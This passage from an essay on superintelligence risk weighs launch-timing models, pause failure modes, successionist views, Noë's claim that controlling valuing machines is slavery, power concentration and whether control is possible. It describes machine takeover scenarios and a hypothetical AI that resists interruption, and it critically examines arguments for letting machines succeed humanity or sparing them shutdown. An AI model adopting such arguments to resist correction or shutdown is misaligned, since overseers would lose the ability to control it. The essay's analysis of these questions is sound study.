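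The sharpest disagreement is about future people, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of long-term survival if it waits until the AI risk is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same rate of safety progress, the time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, Binder's model means waiting 29 years and Bostrom's formula means waiting eight months. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of even a few percent, and warned that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept more risk.

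Bostrom says in his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that important factors besides the person-affecting ones would affect which date is best overall. One commenter there still predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration. That seems likely, because the "97%" figure is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, none of which depends on his view about future people. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move research to places with less public scrutiny. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap ahead when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. A society whose leaders are always healthy enough to wait might keep extending it, just as people at the edge of cold water can keep putting off the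 plunge. A short pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals avoids most of these problems, because it ends when a rival catches up.

### Machines as heirs

All these calculations treat the replacement of humanity as a disaster, but successionists disagree. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's descendants. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out once humans had nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for machines to succeed them, not resist it.

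If humans survive for a million years, their descendants may be as different from people today as people today are from *Homo erectus*, and few people find that sad. People are more likely to value humanity for its love, curiosity or understanding than for a particular set of genes. If machines had more of those qualities, preferring humans might look like mere favouritism towards one's own kind.

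However, an intelligence explosion would not guarantee heirs of that sort. The winning machine would be whichever one was best at gaining resources and improving itself. It might have no experiences at all, in which case nobody would enjoy what it achieved. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) adds that a rogue AI might ignore the suffering of weaker creatures, and leaves open whether a future under such an AI would contain more suffering than the alternatives. A successionist who cares what the heirs are like therefore has a strong reason to want control over how they begin.

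According to that essay, digital minds will almost inevitably far surpass biological humans eventually if technology keeps progressing. Inevitability would not make this outcome good or its timing unimportant. If the digital minds' civilisation could last a billion years, delaying it by a century to make sure that they were conscious and decent would shorten it by one ten-millionth.

People already alive also have moral claims. Parents can be glad their children will outlive them and still not agree to die early to make room. A peaceful succession over many generations, in which people chose to have fewer children or merge with machines, would be very different from one in which machines took what living people needed.

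### Controlling minds that matter

Controlling the machines might be wrong in itself if they had minds that mattered morally. The philosopher Alva Noë makes this case in WNYC's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*. In 2015 he considered the singularity science fiction, since nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba, but he was shocked to hear Bostrom say on the radio that people should give superintelligent machines human values. Noë thinks that if machines can't have values, people are only talking about safe appliances. But he thinks any machine that can have values also has needs and interests of its own, which makes it a person, and that imposing values on it amounts to slavery. In his view, people would have to persuade such machines that humans matter.

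A machine could have values without being a person. A theorem-proving machine could pursue an aim, plan around obstacles and resist interruption without being able to suffer or enjoy anything. It would be dangerous for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave, and controlling it would wrong nobody. Noë's two cases are a safe appliance and a person, so they leave out this machine.

Overriding someone's values also differs from influencing which values they start with. A slave owner takes a person who already has a life and wishes of their own and forces them to serve someone else's. A new AI system has no earlier wishes for its engineers to override, and they can't avoid shaping its values, since even careless training produces some. Parents teach children to be kind without enslaving them, but this comparison supports teaching a machine kindness better than teaching it to want only its owner's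 profit. Whether it is acceptable to design a being to be happy as a servant remains an uncomfortable question.

Noë's worry applies more to some kinds of control than to others. Refusing to build a mind wrongs no existing machine, so his argument doesn't count against prevention or delay. Confinement and shutdown are harder to justify. Societies restrict people who might be dangerous, for instance through quarantine, but they usually require evidence, a time limit and some kind of appeal. If a machine might be conscious, its keepers could at least save its state when they stop it and avoid running it in conditions it appears to find distressing. Forethought's paper lists the rights of digital beings among the matters that need laws before an intelligence explosion. Once a company owned millions of such minds, it would have a strong financial reason to deny that they had any rights.

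### Who holds the controls

On one view, people might be safer if nobody had much control over the singularity, because a method that makes a machine obey also makes it a better weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a global ban could push the world towards totalitarianism.

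A lack of control wouldn't spread power evenly. The fastest company or army would still have the most capable machines, and outsiders would have even fewer ways to restrain it. Controls that make machines obey can give their owner dangerous power, but controls on the owner, such as audits and reporting rules, limit what the owner can do unseen.

Suppose that without any control there is a 10% chance that machines take over and a 5% chance that a dictator does. Better methods of making machines obey cut the first chance to 3% but raise the second to 10%. Because the chance of a machine takeover falls by seven percentage points and the chance of a dictatorship rises by five, the change is worthwhile unless a permanent dictatorship is more than 1.4 times as bad as a machine takeover. Someone who expects the machines to kill everyone will probably find the change worthwhile, but someone who expects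 them to rule mildly may not.

People can also improve this trade-off. The Forethought paper suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Chan and colleagues propose that governments could require AI systems to follow the law, and that citizens should have AI capable of detecting and challenging abuses. These measures carry risks too, because giving more people access to a very capable system creates more chances for someone to make a biological weapon with it.

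### If control is impossible

The remaining argument against control is that it can't succeed. If Vinge and Yampolskiy are right, spending money on control and delaying cures will achieve nothing.

This follows only if the chance of success is zero, and none of the proofs establishes that. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is only a 5% chance that a superintelligence can be controlled, but that if it can, a research programme would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The programme would then improve the overall odds by 5% of five percentage points, or 0.25 points, the same figure that gave 20 million lives. The pessimist can therefore accept nearly all of Yampolskiy's case and still favour the research.

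*The intelligence explosion revisited* also gives grounds for less pessimism. It distinguishes an individual's intelligence from the wider ability to solve problems with tools, which has improved enormously while human brains have hardly changed. It expects machines to overtake people in this wider ability gradually, so that human organisations could keep control, and argues that effort should go into finding ways to do so. This argument depends on a slow transition, which the growth models don't guarantee.

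Doubting that one kind of control will work can also be a reason to favour another. Yudkowsky and Soares think that aligning a superintelligence with present methods is hopeless, and conclude that countries should ban its development. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building one eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically enhanced geniuses.

A more modest version of the objection is that the effort would do more good elsewhere. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats a superintelligence as one more agent able to end civilisation, when many molecular biologists might already be able to. If there are 3,000 such biologists, a machine 100 times as likely to end civilisation as any one of them adds as much risk as 100 more biologists, which shortens civilisation's expected life by only about 3%. On this argument, people should first close the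 routes to catastrophe, because the risk a superintelligence can add is limited by the routes humans leave open.

Closing those routes is good advice because it would help against both machines and people. But the comparison fails if a superintelligence can find routes that no biologist knows about, or can break the defences people have built. 100 copies of a machine could also share a plan, unlike 100 separate biologists.

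Partial control can be dangerous because it can create false confidence. Imagine a company that would never release a machine with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its researchers find a safeguard that cuts the chance to 20%, and the company releases the machine. The safeguard works, but humanity's risk from that machine has risen from zero to 20%. Binder's model similarly implies that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because some people will use the extra safety to take bigger risks.

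If the company was going to release the machine anyway, the same safeguard instead cuts the risk from 50% to 20%. The value of partial control therefore depends on what the builders would have done without it. Partial control is more likely to help when companies are already racing, or when a safeguard comes with a limit on acceptable risk, so that nobody can treat an improvement as permission to launch.
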